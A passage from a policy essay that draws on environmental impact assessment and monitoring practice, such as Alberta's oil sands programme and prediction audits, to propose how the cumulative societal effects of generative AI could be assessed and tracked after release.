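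The province argued that it would break the treaty only if it left the community with no meaningful right to hunt, fish or trap. Justice Emily Burke applied a lower threshold, asking whether development had significantly diminished those rights. She found that it had, and that the province's system for approving projects had no adequate way to account for cumulative effects. She barred the province from authorising further development that would add to the breach, but suspended that order for six months so the two sides could negotiate.

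The province did not appeal. In an agreement signed in January 2023, it promised a restoration fund of 200 million Canadian dollars. It also limited new disturbance from oil and gas to a total of 750 hectares a year, a cap that decades of project assessments had not produced.

The treaty was decisive because it gave a particular community an enforceable right against the province, and the judge could compare the state of the whole territory with that right. Few people could bring such a case over generative AI, because no treaty guarantees anyone reliable public information and no single government approved all the chatbots. Even with a treaty, the case took six years, including 160 days of trial, and by then most of the damage had happened.

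### Was the duty unworkable or unwelcome?

Many assessors barely carried out the duty to assess cumulative effects, even where it existed. In *Cumulative Impacts in Environmental Assessments* (1995), McCold and Holman reviewed 89 of the shorter assessments that American agencies write. Fewer than half mentioned cumulative impacts, and most of those that did gave no evidence for their conclusions. In *Cumulative Effects Assessment* (2002), Cooper and Sheate reviewed 50 British environmental statements. About half mentioned cumulative effects, and far fewer discussed them in detail. Both studies are old, but the duty was supposed to be in full force during the years they cover.

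These results suggest that the duty was poorly suited to single projects. A company that wants to build one pipeline does not know its competitors' plans and cannot make them share their data. It also has no authority over the other projects, so it can do little about the combined effects it finds. If ten companies apply to work in one valley, each has to pay for much the same regional study.

Supporters of the American changes also point to delay. Joule Post cites a study by the research institute Resources for the Future, which found that nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects with a full environmental statement went to court. The challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 months for the others. The Breakthrough Institute examined 387 appeals-court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation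 delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average.

Delay on that scale matters, especially for projects that would reduce pollution. But these figures cover all kinds of lawsuits, so they cannot show how much of the delay came from cumulative analysis. Opponents may also be more likely to sue over projects that were already difficult, in which case some of the 15-month gap would have existed without the lawsuits.

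Other evidence suggests that the changes were political. The council removed the definition under one president, restored it under the next and removed it again when the first returned, although assessing cumulative effects had not become any harder or easier in between. In its February 2025 guidance, according to the Harvard timeline, the council told agencies to put "efficiency and certainty over any other policy objectives". The legal scholar Dan Farber writes in *What's Left of NEPA?* (2026) that the act has been dramatically weakened over three years and that reformers still treat weakening it further as a priority.

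But party politics can't be the whole explanation. No justice dissented in *Seven County*. The new law had two Democrats among its four original sponsors and passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33. *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that the law deeply divided Democrats. *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), by the campaign group Earthjustice, shows why. It praises the bill's electricity grid reforms, which would help clean energy, but warns that the bill puts speed above deliberation and makes it harder for agencies to respond to new science.

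Both explanations are probably right about different things. Poor assessments and slow lawsuits are good reasons to stop asking each sponsor to study a whole region, but not to stop studying the region. Swett's claim that the work was a waste goes well beyond objecting to who did it. A law on AI should not rely on each company to add up the effects of its competitors' products.

### Putting a public body in charge

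Strategic environmental assessment evaluates plans rather than individual projects. Before a government decides where to allow wind farms, for example, it can compare several patterns of development along a coast and rule out the worst. Nelson notes that many scholars consider this a better way to deal with cumulative effects, because it covers a larger area and a longer period, and starts before anyone has invested in a particular site.

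Governments use strategic assessment much less often than project assessment, and critics say it sometimes has little influence on decisions. However, Nelson looked at Australia's Great Barrier Reef ten years after a strategic assessment there and found that the assessment had significantly influenced measures to improve water quality.

Canada's Impact Assessment Act also provides for regional assessments, which a minister can assign to a committee. The committee for the first one, on exploratory oil and gas drilling off eastern Newfoundland, reported in 2020. Soon afterwards the government exempted exploratory wells in that area from individual federal assessment if they met a set of conditions, which spared companies from repeating similar studies. Environmental groups went to court, arguing that the committee had not dealt properly with cumulative effects, but they lost. Any mistake in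 the regional assessment would affect every exempted well, so a regional study that replaces project reviews needs regular updating.

Assessment alone is not enough, whoever does it. Nelson sets out four functions that laws have to perform together. Suppose farms, towns and factories all take water from one river:

- *Conceptualisation* means deciding what to protect, such as enough water in summer for fish to spawn.
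- *Information* means measuring the river's flow and recording how much everyone takes.
- *Regulatory intervention* means changing what people do, for instance through a limit on the total or payments to farmers who use less.
- *Coordination* means getting the authorities upstream and downstream, and those for farming and fisheries, to work towards the same goal.

If one function is missing, the others achieve much less. A limit on withdrawals cannot be enforced if nobody records them, and even good records will not protect the fish if no authority can reduce withdrawals.

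Nelson observes that environmental assessment mostly produces information, and that many harmful activities are too small to trigger it. Water law, by contrast, can cap total withdrawals from a river, and pollution law can cap total discharges into it. Some newer pollution laws impose a general duty of care on every activity, whatever its size. Planning law also covers small developments, but generally not existing uses. The EU AI Act has a similar gap, since its high-risk rules will exempt many products already on sale.

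The functions needed to assess generative AI could likewise come from several laws. Election law might define what voters need to know, and consumer law might let a regulator order corrections. Waiting for a single comprehensive AI assessment act would leave existing government powers unused. But without a coordinating body, the election authority and the consumer regulator might each assume that the other was monitoring the effects.

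### An environment agency for AI

Smuha's proposal is mainly about gathering information. The European Environment Agency collects data through a network of national agencies and ministries and publishes independent reports on the state of the environment. It does not approve projects or fine polluters. Smuha suggests that the EU similarly assign a new or existing agency to gather impartial information about the short- and long-term effects of AI systems on particular societal interests.

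One reason to have a public agency is that responsibility for AI is spread across three levels. Parts from several companies may interact within a system, many employees may shape the result within an organisation that uses it, and many organisations may use similar systems at once. A company could investigate the first level, and perhaps some of its customers could investigate the second, but only an outside body could observe the third.

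The agency would need indicators for abstract interests such as the rule of law. Smuha suggests breaking them into parts, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index, which scores countries on measures such as limits on government power and access to civil justice. But a country's score would fall if its courts slowed down, whether the cause was an algorithm or a budget cut, so the agency would also need the comparisons that economists and ecologists use to identify causes.

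Several official bodies already assess AI, but none closely resembles this agency. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, brings together more than 100 experts with the backing of some 30 countries. They review published research on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses, including its effects on jobs and people's autonomy, and ways to manage those risks, but they do not recommend policies. The report is valuable for settling what is known, but it can only record a gap where nobody has measured an effect.

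The United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must produce an annual summary of policy-relevant evidence without prescribing policy. The panel has a broader mandate than the safety report and represents more of the world. Like the safety report, it depends mostly on research that others choose to do.

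National AI institutes produce new evidence, mostly about models. The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test whether advanced models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The British institute has also studied effects on people. In experiments by its researchers and their colleagues, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

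Such an experiment measures the effect a conversation can have under controlled conditions. The equivalent of the European Environment Agency would also record each year how many people discuss politics with chatbots and whether false beliefs are becoming more common. None of the three kinds of body has that job. Giving it to a national institute would be quicker than founding an agency, but the institutes depend on developers for early access to models and so could be reluctant to publish unwelcome findings about those developers' products. A national statistics office would be more independent and already knows how to repeat a survey for decades, but it would need technical help from the institute.

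### What an assessment of schools might look like

Schools are a good place to try a sector-wide assessment because a ministry oversees them, they keep lists of their pupils, and the pupils take examinations at known ages. The following sketch assumes that an education ministry asks the country's statistics office to study pupils aged 11 to 16 for ten years.

The office would begin with what schools are for, and only then list the AI products that might affect it. A panel of parents, teachers and older pupils could help choose the valued components. They might settle on these:

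| Valued component | Yearly measurement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to write without help | Essays that a random sample of pupils write in class, without devices | The statistics office |
| Grades that people can trust | Gap between marks for homework and marks in supervised exams | Schools and exam boards |
| Equal opportunity | Differences in essay scores between richer and poorer areas | The statistics office |
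| Time with teachers | Diaries from a sample of teachers | The statistics office |
| Pupils' privacy | Number of AI products that hold data about each pupil | A register that schools complete |

Next, the office would list the stressors. Schools would register the tutoring programs, writing assistants and marking tools they provide. No school controls the chatbots that pupils use at home, which are probably more important, so a confidential survey would have to cover those.

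Adding up the effects for each pupil could reveal something that no subject teacher would notice. Suppose a pupil's five teachers each allow an AI tool that cuts the pupil's drafting time by six minutes a week. That seems trivial to each teacher, but the pupil loses half an hour of drafting a week, or nearly 20 hours over a 39-week school year. The effects might also interact. A pupil who stops planning essays in history can still practise in English, unless a tool does the planning there too.

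The office could collect essays from a sample of schools. Taking 30 pupils from each of 200 schools would provide 6,000 essays a year. Pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another, so if 15% of the variation in scores lies between schools, these essays would give only about as much precision as 1,100 from pupils sampled independently. That would usually be enough to detect a fall in the average score of about 0.12 standard deviations between two years, which would move a pupil from the middle of the original distribution to about its 45th percentile. Examiners would have to mark some old essays alongside the new ones, without knowing which were which, so that a change in marking standards was not mistaken for a change in writing.

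A fall in scores would not prove that AI was responsible. Introducing a new tool to schools in random order would help measure its effect, but not the effect of the chatbots already on pupils' phones. To study those chatbots, the office could follow the same pupils over time and check whether the heaviest users fell behind classmates who had written equally well at the start. That evidence would be weaker, because losing interest in school might itself lead pupils to use chatbots.

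The office should look for benefits with equal care. Pupils with dyslexia, or whose parents don't speak the school's language, might write better on their own after a year with a patient tutor. The office would publish results for each group because an average could hide these gains.

AI companies could help by reporting how often school-age users ask for a finished essay and how often they ask for an explanation. The office would need legal authority to demand these figures, with rules to keep individual conversations private. Without the figures, it could still measure pupils' writing, but would struggle to tell which products or features were causing harm.

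The ministry would not always have to wait for that answer. If pupils were getting worse at writing without help, it could tell schools to set more essays in class, whichever company's chatbot the pupils were using at home.

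## Monitoring after approval in environmental practice

A ten-year study of pupils' writing would achieve little unless officials kept collecting the essays, published the scores and acted when they fell. Environmental practitioners call this work follow-up, and much of their decades of experience with it has been discouraging. *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Ahammed, 2007) ranks monitoring and auditing among the weakest parts of the assessment process worldwide.

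### Five tasks and three kinds of check

*Impact Assessment Follow-up* (Arts and Morrison-Saunders, 2022) divides follow-up into five tasks. BC Hydro's work on mercury at Site C illustrates four of them: testing the fish (monitoring), comparing the readings with the forecast (evaluation), changing the advice on safe servings (management) and explaining the results to the people who eat the fish (communication). The fifth, governance, settles who does this work, who pays and who decides. The International Association for Impact Assessment's *EIA follow-up* (2007), an earlier version of the same guidance, did not list governance as a separate task.

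Monitoring can serve three purposes. Inspectors check compliance, such as whether BC Hydro releases as much water as its approval requires. Biologists check effects by measuring how much mercury levels in the fish have changed, ideally in comparison with a similar lake that has no dam. Auditors check predictions by comparing the measured change with the forecast.

These checks can have different results. BC Hydro could release enough water every day, and mercury in fish could still rise. If it doubled instead of tripling, the forecast would be wrong, but people would still be eating more mercury. For a chatbot, an inspector might check whether the developer had installed a promised filter. A researcher would measure how many people still received dangerous advice, and an auditor would compare that number with the developer's forecast.

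Compliance is usually the cheapest of the three to check and the easiest to enforce, because the permit states what the sponsor must do. But a compliance check can't reveal harm that the permit doesn't mention. Jeff Brook, a former Canadian government scientist, told the Canadian news outlet The Narwhal that regulations "tell you to look under the light post" and that a lot lies elsewhere. To find that harm, someone has to measure effects directly. Checking predictions mostly helps the people who assess the next project, so a sponsor that already has its approval has little reason to pay for it.

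### Legal duties to monitor

Since 2014, Article 8a of the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011) has required member states to ensure that project sponsors carry out the protective measures in their approvals. Member states must also decide how to monitor significant adverse effects. The indicators and the length of monitoring must be proportionate to the project's nature, location and size and to the significance of its effects. Officials can rely on monitoring that other laws already require.

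The approval has to include monitoring measures only "where appropriate", which leaves national authorities a lot of discretion. Article 8a also doesn't say what anyone must do if the results are bad. And because it concerns significant adverse effects, an authority could reasonably limit monitoring to the effects the assessment identified.

The EU's separate directive on strategic assessment is better on this last point. Its Article 10 requires member states to monitor the significant effects of carrying out a plan, partly so that they can find unforeseen harm early and remedy it. This makes Article 10 the more useful model for generative AI, where the first list of harms is likely to be incomplete.

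Canadian law goes furthest in checking predictions. According to *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA*, the country's 1992 act tied follow-up to checking how accurate forecasts were and how well protective measures worked. The Impact Assessment Act of 2019 kept both aims and requires the minister to make a follow-up programme a condition of approving a project. BC Hydro got its approval under an earlier act with the same two aims, so it has to compare its forecasts of water and ice with measurements for 20 years.

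Under Article 27 of China's 2002 environmental impact assessment law, a project's sponsor must organise a "post-assessment" if construction or operation does not match the approved assessment. The sponsor must also make improvements and report to the authorities that approved the project. The authority that approved the assessment can itself order a post-assessment.

A new environmental code has absorbed and replaced that law, as Ge explains in *China's New Environmental Governance Framework and the Future of Public Interest Litigation*. CMS's *PRC Supreme People's Court Issued a Judicial Interpretation* gives the code's starting date as 15 August 2026 and notes that the old law still governs earlier events. Article 109 of the National People's Congress' *Ecological and Environmental Code of the People's Republic of China* (2026) repeats the rule on post-assessment almost unchanged.

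The Chinese rule depends on somebody noticing the mismatch. The sponsor is best placed to notice it, but would have to pay for the new assessment and the improvements. Article 110 partly makes up for this weakness by requiring officials to inspect operating projects and, after serious pollution or damage, to find the cause and determine who is responsible.

The United States has the weakest duty of the four. The National Environmental Policy Act does not require agencies to monitor after they decide. The 1978 regulations, which are no longer in force, said that agencies could monitor and should do so in important cases. Some American projects are closely monitored under other laws. For example, a factory with a permit to discharge waste into a river usually has to test that waste and report the results. Such monitoring covers compliance and some effects, but it doesn't show whether the original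 environmental statement was right.

### How many predictions came true

In the 1980s, American researchers compared 29 federal environmental statements with what happened after the projects went ahead. The projects included dams, motorways, nuclear plants and housing. The statements contained 1,105 forecasts, of which fewer than a quarter gave a number and only one gave a numerical probability.

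The researchers looked for evidence on 239 predicted effects and found adequate figures for 53% of them. For many others, they relied on documents, interviews or simple facts, such as whether an agency had taken a promised measure. They rated 69 predictions (29%) as accurate or arguably so, and only 15 (6%) as plainly wrong. Another 64 (27%) were right mainly because they were vague. Many of the rest were too high or too low, or predicted an effect that nobody could detect in erratic records.

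One of the vague forecasts, for a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota, was that the school system had "sufficient capacity" for the extra pupils. The nearest school had about 300 pupils at the time and had taught almost 600 a few years earlier, so the forecast would have been right whether the number fell or nearly doubled. A much bolder statement, for a housing estate in Virginia, said there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting a nearby firing range. That forecast was specific enough to be clearly proved wrong in April 1983, when a few dozen stray bullets hit houses and gardens on the estate.

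An auditor can test a forecast only if it states what will change, by how much, where and by when, and how to measure the change. If a statement predicts "some disturbance to wildlife", the auditor could judge it right by choosing a species that declined, or wrong by choosing one that didn't. A vague forecast can still help the person who approves a project. Officials in St Paul, for example, needed to know whether the schools had room, which they did. After approval, a vague forecast is much less useful because it doesn't specify how much change should cause concern.

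The success rate also depends on how vague forecasts are counted. If the American researchers had counted all 64 vague forecasts as accurate, the rate would have been 56% instead of 29%. If they had left them out, it would have been 39%.

*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), a British study, took a stricter approach and excluded untestable predictions from its accuracy rate. The researchers could test 488 (56%) of 865 predictions from 28 projects, and 383 of those (79%) were accurate or nearly so. They could not test the remaining 377, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or the timing was wrong.

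The 79% success rate applies only to the British predictions that could be tested. The researchers confirmed 44% of the full 865, so the rate for all of them could be anywhere from 44%, if every untestable prediction was wrong, to 88%, if every one was accurate. Untestable predictions may well be less accurate on average, since an assessor who is unsure has a good reason to write vaguely.

An Australian audit by R.C. Buckley was less favourable. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* reports that he reviewed 181 environmental statements and in 1991 found their predictions less than 50% accurate. That figure measures how close the forecasts came on average, not how many were right, so it isn't comparable with the British 79%. The same article cites Joanne Treweek's view that the lack of monitoring has held back better prediction methods and makes ecological assessment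 useless for regulation.

Treweek's conclusion about regulation seems too strong for assessment as a whole. In the American audit, forecasts about protective measures were more reliable than forecasts about effects, because agencies generally did what they had promised. An assessment can therefore protect a river even if it forecasts the river's condition poorly. Treweek's point about methods is harder to answer, because assessors cannot improve their forecasts if they never learn how earlier ones turned out.

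The American and British audits both found few unpredicted effects. In the American projects, only three effects were entirely unpredicted, one of them harmful, and the British researchers found six. This offers some reassurance to anyone who shares Christian Sandvig's fear that many harms are impossible to foresee. But environmental statements list so many possible effects that few are left out. The American statements covered 188 kinds. The researchers also looked for surprises mainly by interviewing people who knew the projects, who could report only what they had noticed.

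The statements in the American audit described another five effects so weakly that the researchers did not count them as properly predicted. In one case, the Army Corps of Engineers had flatly denied an effect that the Environmental Protection Agency warned about, and the effect then occurred. An auditor should therefore read the public comments on a forecast as well as the forecast.

These audits are between 26 and almost 40 years old, and there is little newer evidence. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, published by EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, refers to only a handful of studies that have tried to verify predictions. Practitioners do have guidance on follow-up. Arts and Morrison-Saunders set out 15 principles for it, and *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA Follow-Up* (2019) offers 24 criteria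 for judging it. Yet in a recent paper on governance, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues still describe putting follow-up into practice as overlooked.

### Alberta's shared monitoring programme

The oil sands of northern Alberta are deposits of sand mixed with heavy, tar-like oil. About two dozen companies hold permits to operate there. They affect the same air, rivers and wildlife, so no company could measure their combined effect by monitoring only its own site. The governments of Canada and Alberta have run a joint monitoring programme since February 2012. They set it up after campaigners abroad attacked the region's "dirty oil" and a federal panel recommended monitoring that was scientifically rigorous and open to the public.

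The Oil Sands Monitoring Program tracks air, water, land and biodiversity and evaluates whether changes are linked to oil sands development, according to the Auditor General of Alberta's *Reporting on the Oil Sands Monitoring Program* (2026). Oil sands companies pay for the programme, and a provincial regulation lets Alberta collect up to 50 million Canadian dollars a year from them.

Each company therefore contributes to one regional study instead of investigating its competitors, and the companies do not hire the scientists who measure their effects. A similar levy on AI developers could pay for assessing a whole sector.

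A committee of government, industry and Indigenous representatives oversees oil sands monitoring in Alberta. In *Setting the record straight on oilsands monitoring in Alberta*, the province's former environment minister Jason Nixon responded to critics by saying that the province did not make decisions alone. The committee approved the 2024–29 plan by consensus, according to the Government of Canada's *Oil sands monitoring documents and reports*. But when members disagree, the committee's two chairs, both senior government officials, decide. Alberta also makes the final decision on funding.

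The main complaint is about funding. The Fitzhugh's *Alberta won't increase oil sands monitoring funds* describes a March 2025 letter on the subject from the committee's Indigenous members to the chairs. They calculated that work costing 50 million dollars in 2013 now cost about 66.5 million, while the industry had nearly doubled in size. Scientists and communities had asked for roughly 76 million dollars of monitoring that year, and the budget was 54.5 million. The letter objected to large proposed cuts in wetland and biodiversity monitoring. Its signatories said they would prefer no monitoring to poor monitoring, because poor monitoring only gives the impression that somebody has dealt with the problem.

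The minister's press secretary replied that the requests included duplicate and overlapping work, but gave no examples. The press secretary also pointed out that the budget had risen by more than 5 million dollars since 2022. Much of the latest increase was money the programme had not spent in earlier years because of the pandemic and slow hiring, contracting and approvals, so a higher cap would not have solved every problem. Still, even the 2025 budget was about 18% below the 2013 cap adjusted for inflation.

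The gap may widen. The Government of Alberta's *A new era of oil sands growth* (2026), a November announcement, sets a goal of doubling the province's oil production to eight million barrels a day. At that rate, 50 million dollars a year would come to less than two cents a barrel. Monitoring costs don't rise in proportion to production, but new mines disturb new land, and a fixed cap doesn't rise to cover the extra monitoring.

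The Narwhal obtained records naming at least 16 companies with late or unpaid fees, after the province lost a three-year fight to keep the names secret. In 2018, Imperial Oil was late with a $2.15 million payment, and the records list a penalty of $64,567, or about 3%. The company blames a system problem and denies receiving a penalty. The province wrote off the debts of other companies that had failed.

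For years the public also had little information about what the money bought. In 2018 the auditor general found the programme's annual report late, unclear and incomplete. When the auditor general checked again in 2023, the environment department had not published an annual report for more than three years. The department then set internal deadlines, released the four missing reports in late 2024, and published its 2024–25 report only two weeks late. In April 2026 the auditor general concluded that the department had fixed the problem.

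That conclusion covers less than it seems to. In 2024 the committee limited annual reports to describing the monitoring work. Separate reports on the state of the environment are now meant to address whether the environment is getting worse and whether the oil sands are contributing. By April 2026 the department had released the surface water report but had announced no dates for the reports on air, groundwater, wetlands and biodiversity. The programme also publishes scientific papers, but a resident would have to piece the answer together from them.

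Some of the programme's own participants also complained of poor communication, a lack of overall direction and a funding cap that inflation was eroding, according to an internal survey reported in CTV News' *Survey finds oilsands environmental monitoring ineffective after 10 years*. Only 26 of the 112 people surveyed replied, and dissatisfied people may have been more likely to do so. But the complaints about funding and communication match what the Indigenous members and the auditor general found.

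### Conditions for effective follow-up

One of the best examples of follow-up in the American audit concerned the Army Corps of Engineers' plan to deepen a Massachusetts river channel by blasting rock close to petroleum storage tanks. The Corps promised that no blast would shake the nearest building on shore at more than 0.5 inches per second, and it hired a consultant to measure every blast. In 36 days of blasting, only three readings exceeded 0.23 inches per second. One of those was 0.53, close to the 0.52 produced by a small child jumping on a carpeted floor in the same house. The researchers rounded the 0.53 down and accepted it.

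The case was easy to judge, partly because the effect was immediate and had only one possible cause, and partly because the Corps had stated a number, a place and a method of measurement in advance. But the Corps should also have said how much measurement error to allow, since a strict inspector would have called the reading of 0.53 a breach.

The blasting promise also made clear who had to do what. Arts and Morrison-Saunders recommend clear accountability for each part of follow-up, which matters more when many parties share the work. If a law states only that "monitoring will take place", the sponsor can wait for the regulator and the regulator for the sponsor. Canada's federal approvals avoid this by addressing each condition to the company. Shared programmes need the same clarity about who interprets the data. Alberta's programme collected measurements long before it had a timetable for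 explaining them.

Funding for monitoring has to last as long as the effects do and arrive on time. The Wood Buffalo Environmental Association, which monitors the region's air, reports in its *2025-2026 Progress Report Q4* (2026) that it learned of its budget on 28 April 2025, four weeks into the financial year. The notice cut its funding and changed its work plan. A gap in the measurements is hard to repair because nobody can sample last year's air. A levy that rose with inflation and covered several years at a time would make such cuts less likely.

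Publication works best when the date and the list of questions are fixed. Alberta aims to publish its annual report by 30 September, but the law does not require this, and the department missed the date by years until the auditor general had complained twice. This supports the use of independent auditors, because the auditor general could not fine the department but made the failure difficult to ignore by returning to the same recommendation in 2023 and 2026. A legal deadline would have given the public grounds to complain sooner.

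Enforcement has to cover the data as well as the project. Under China's new code, a monitoring firm that falsifies results risks losing its licence, and the people responsible face fines of up to 50,000 yuan and bans of five to ten years from the profession, according to Enviliance (2026), a consultancy. If a company refuses to correct a violation, its fine can grow daily without limit. Such penalties don't work against a company that has gone bankrupt, as Alberta found with its unpaid fees. A regulator can protect itself by collecting the money for monitoring before it approves the project. The same precaution would make sense for a young AI company, since the effects of its product might outlast the company.

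## Monitoring generative AI after release

A chatbot's developer can record every message that users send, whereas a biologist has to catch a trout to measure its mercury. AI companies therefore have far more data about how people use their products than most environmental monitors collect. But these records don't show what happens to users afterwards, and companies keep most of them private.

### Who holds which information

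Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide information about AI in use into three kinds:

- *Model integration and usage* covers which products contain a model, which industries use it, and how much. The model's host usually holds this. A host runs the model on its servers, and may be the developer itself or a cloud company.
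- *Application usage* covers what people do with a particular product. The company that makes the product holds this. When Duolingo built a language-learning service on OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, it received the learners' usage data. The host processes such data too, but its customers often expect it not to look.
- *Impacts and incidents* covers effects on people and society, including near misses. Nobody holds all of this, because the evidence is scattered among hospitals, schools, courts, newspapers and statistics offices.

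OpenAI develops, hosts and sells ChatGPT, so it holds the first two kinds for that product. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it at home, and then no company has a record of its use.

Each kind of information is much more useful when combined with the others. If usage data showed that many large employers rank applicants with the same few models, and employment statistics showed that one group gets fewer interviews, a regulator with both could investigate whether the models were responsible. Stein and colleagues want governments to combine the data, since companies have little reason to share it and civil society groups have little access to it. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which combines doctors' reports with data on whole populations and can then add a warning to a drug or withdraw it.

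They also list figures that governments could request, such as use by sector and region, the purposes of requests, and the number of requests a product refuses. Most of these figures have drawbacks. Sector figures may help a company's competitors, and chat logs contain private information. If a company has to report how much misuse it detects, it has a reason to detect less.

### What the law requires

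Several laws now oblige companies to watch for harm after release or to report it.

| Law | Who must comply | What they must do | Does it cover slow societal effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitor the system throughout its life and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Hardly |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Keep assessing systemic risks and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Possibly |
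| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess systemic risks every year | Yes, for one service at a time |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |

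Suppose that over two years many of a chatbot's users gradually come to prefer it to their friends. Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act would not normally apply, because an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system. For a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, Article 72 requires the provider to collect data on whether the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which is the closest these two articles come to addressing cumulative effects.

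Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a reportable incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a listed harm, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. Including "indirectly" broadens the definition, but there still has to be an incident. Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the recent postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. But the postponed sections contain the test for high-risk systems, so the duty to report will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks among its aims.

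Article 55 already applies to the models behind the most popular chatbots. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies' lawyers less inclined to delay one. The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to public health or to society as a whole. However, the voluntary code of practice singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company would have to decide for itself whether to count growing emotional dependence as a further systemic risk.

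California's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower. It depends largely on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Gradual harms, such as friendships fading over two years, don't meet that threshold. New York's law follows California's closely but gives developers less time to report incidents.

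The Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to assess their actual and foreseeable effects, including slow ones, on matters such as elections, public debate and people's mental well-being. The Act already covers the social networks on which AI-generated material spreads, but it covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the chatbot as a very large platform or search engine. Its search function is the most plausible ground for designation. Each company assesses only its own service, so nobody has to report the services' combined effects.

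A developer could therefore meet every incident-reporting duty in the table without telling anyone that a million of its users had become unusually attached to its chatbot.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPT opened the day after ChatGPT's release. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, June 2026) examines its posts to find out what users noticed that nobody had thought to ask about. The study covers 137,154 posts by 89,346 people from December 2022 to November 2025, excluding deleted posts, moderators' posts, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments.

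Instead of choosing topics in advance, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns recurring themes in a body of text, to find 128 themes and link each post to a few of them. They dropped 42 themes that were too general, too rare, or about images or product launches. A language model then labelled every post for the remaining 86. For each theme, the researchers tracked its share of daily posts and fitted a trend line that could bend only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases. They trusted a bend if it appeared in at least half of 100 random resamplings of the posts.

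Most of what Dai and colleagues found was ordinary. Programming fell from 5.0% of the forum's posts in January 2023 to 1.6% in November 2025, and education fell from 5.1% to 1.2%. ChatGPT was still gaining users, so they suggest that these uses had become too routine to post about, or that people had moved to specialised forums. Posts about privacy concerns grew from 0.8% to 2.6%.

The share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy also rose, from 0.7% to 3.0%, and the share about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upwards on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released its GPT-4o model.

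Of 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, only 364 were about both. About 20% of the posts about therapy alone included a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 4.9% of those about companionship alone and 1.8% of all posts. A rise in therapy posts therefore does not necessarily mean a rise in harm.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o. Over the following week, users wrote 1,332 posts complaining about the new version, the loss of the old one or missing conversations, and at least 406 of these posts (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. OpenAI's economists estimated that just under 2% of messages involved companionship or social-emotional issues. Dai and colleagues treat the difference between the two percentages as some evidence of how much these uses matter to people. It could also mean that people who lose a companion are more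 likely to post about it than other users.

The study provides weaker evidence about causes. It allowed trend lines to bend only on release dates, so a rise that began for another reason would appear to start at the nearest release. ChatGPT also gained a memory of past conversations in April 2024, a month before GPT-4o was released, which makes the effects of the two changes hard to separate. The study has no comparison forum, and Dai and colleagues say they are not making a formal causal claim.

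### How PuLSE raises an alert

Dai and colleagues also asked whether someone could have noticed the change while it was happening. Their monitoring procedure, PuLSE (*Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation*), works like this:

1. The program learns 64 themes from the forum's first 16 weeks.
2. Each day, it checks how well those themes describe the new posts. If its error has clearly risen more than 5% above the starting level, it raises an alert and learns the themes again from all the posts so far. This would have happened three times in three years.
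3. A person chooses themes to watch. The program raises an alert when one of them has clearly grown more than 5% above its past average.

An ordinary statistical test, repeated every day for years, would sooner or later raise a false alarm by chance. PuLSE avoids this by treating the evidence as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets each day that the theme's share of posts will exceed the limit:

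new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(x − m))

Here *x* is the theme's share that day, *m* is the limit (1.05 times the past average), and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, which the program sets from earlier results. If the theme has not grown, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning one unit into ten is at most one in ten. The program raises the alert at ten units, so the risk of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. To watch five themes at the same overall risk, it would wait for 50 units on each.

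That protection makes the alert slower. If the limit were 1% of posts and the theme's share jumped to 3% and stayed there, the gambler's money would grow by at most 2% a day and take nearly four months to reach ten units.

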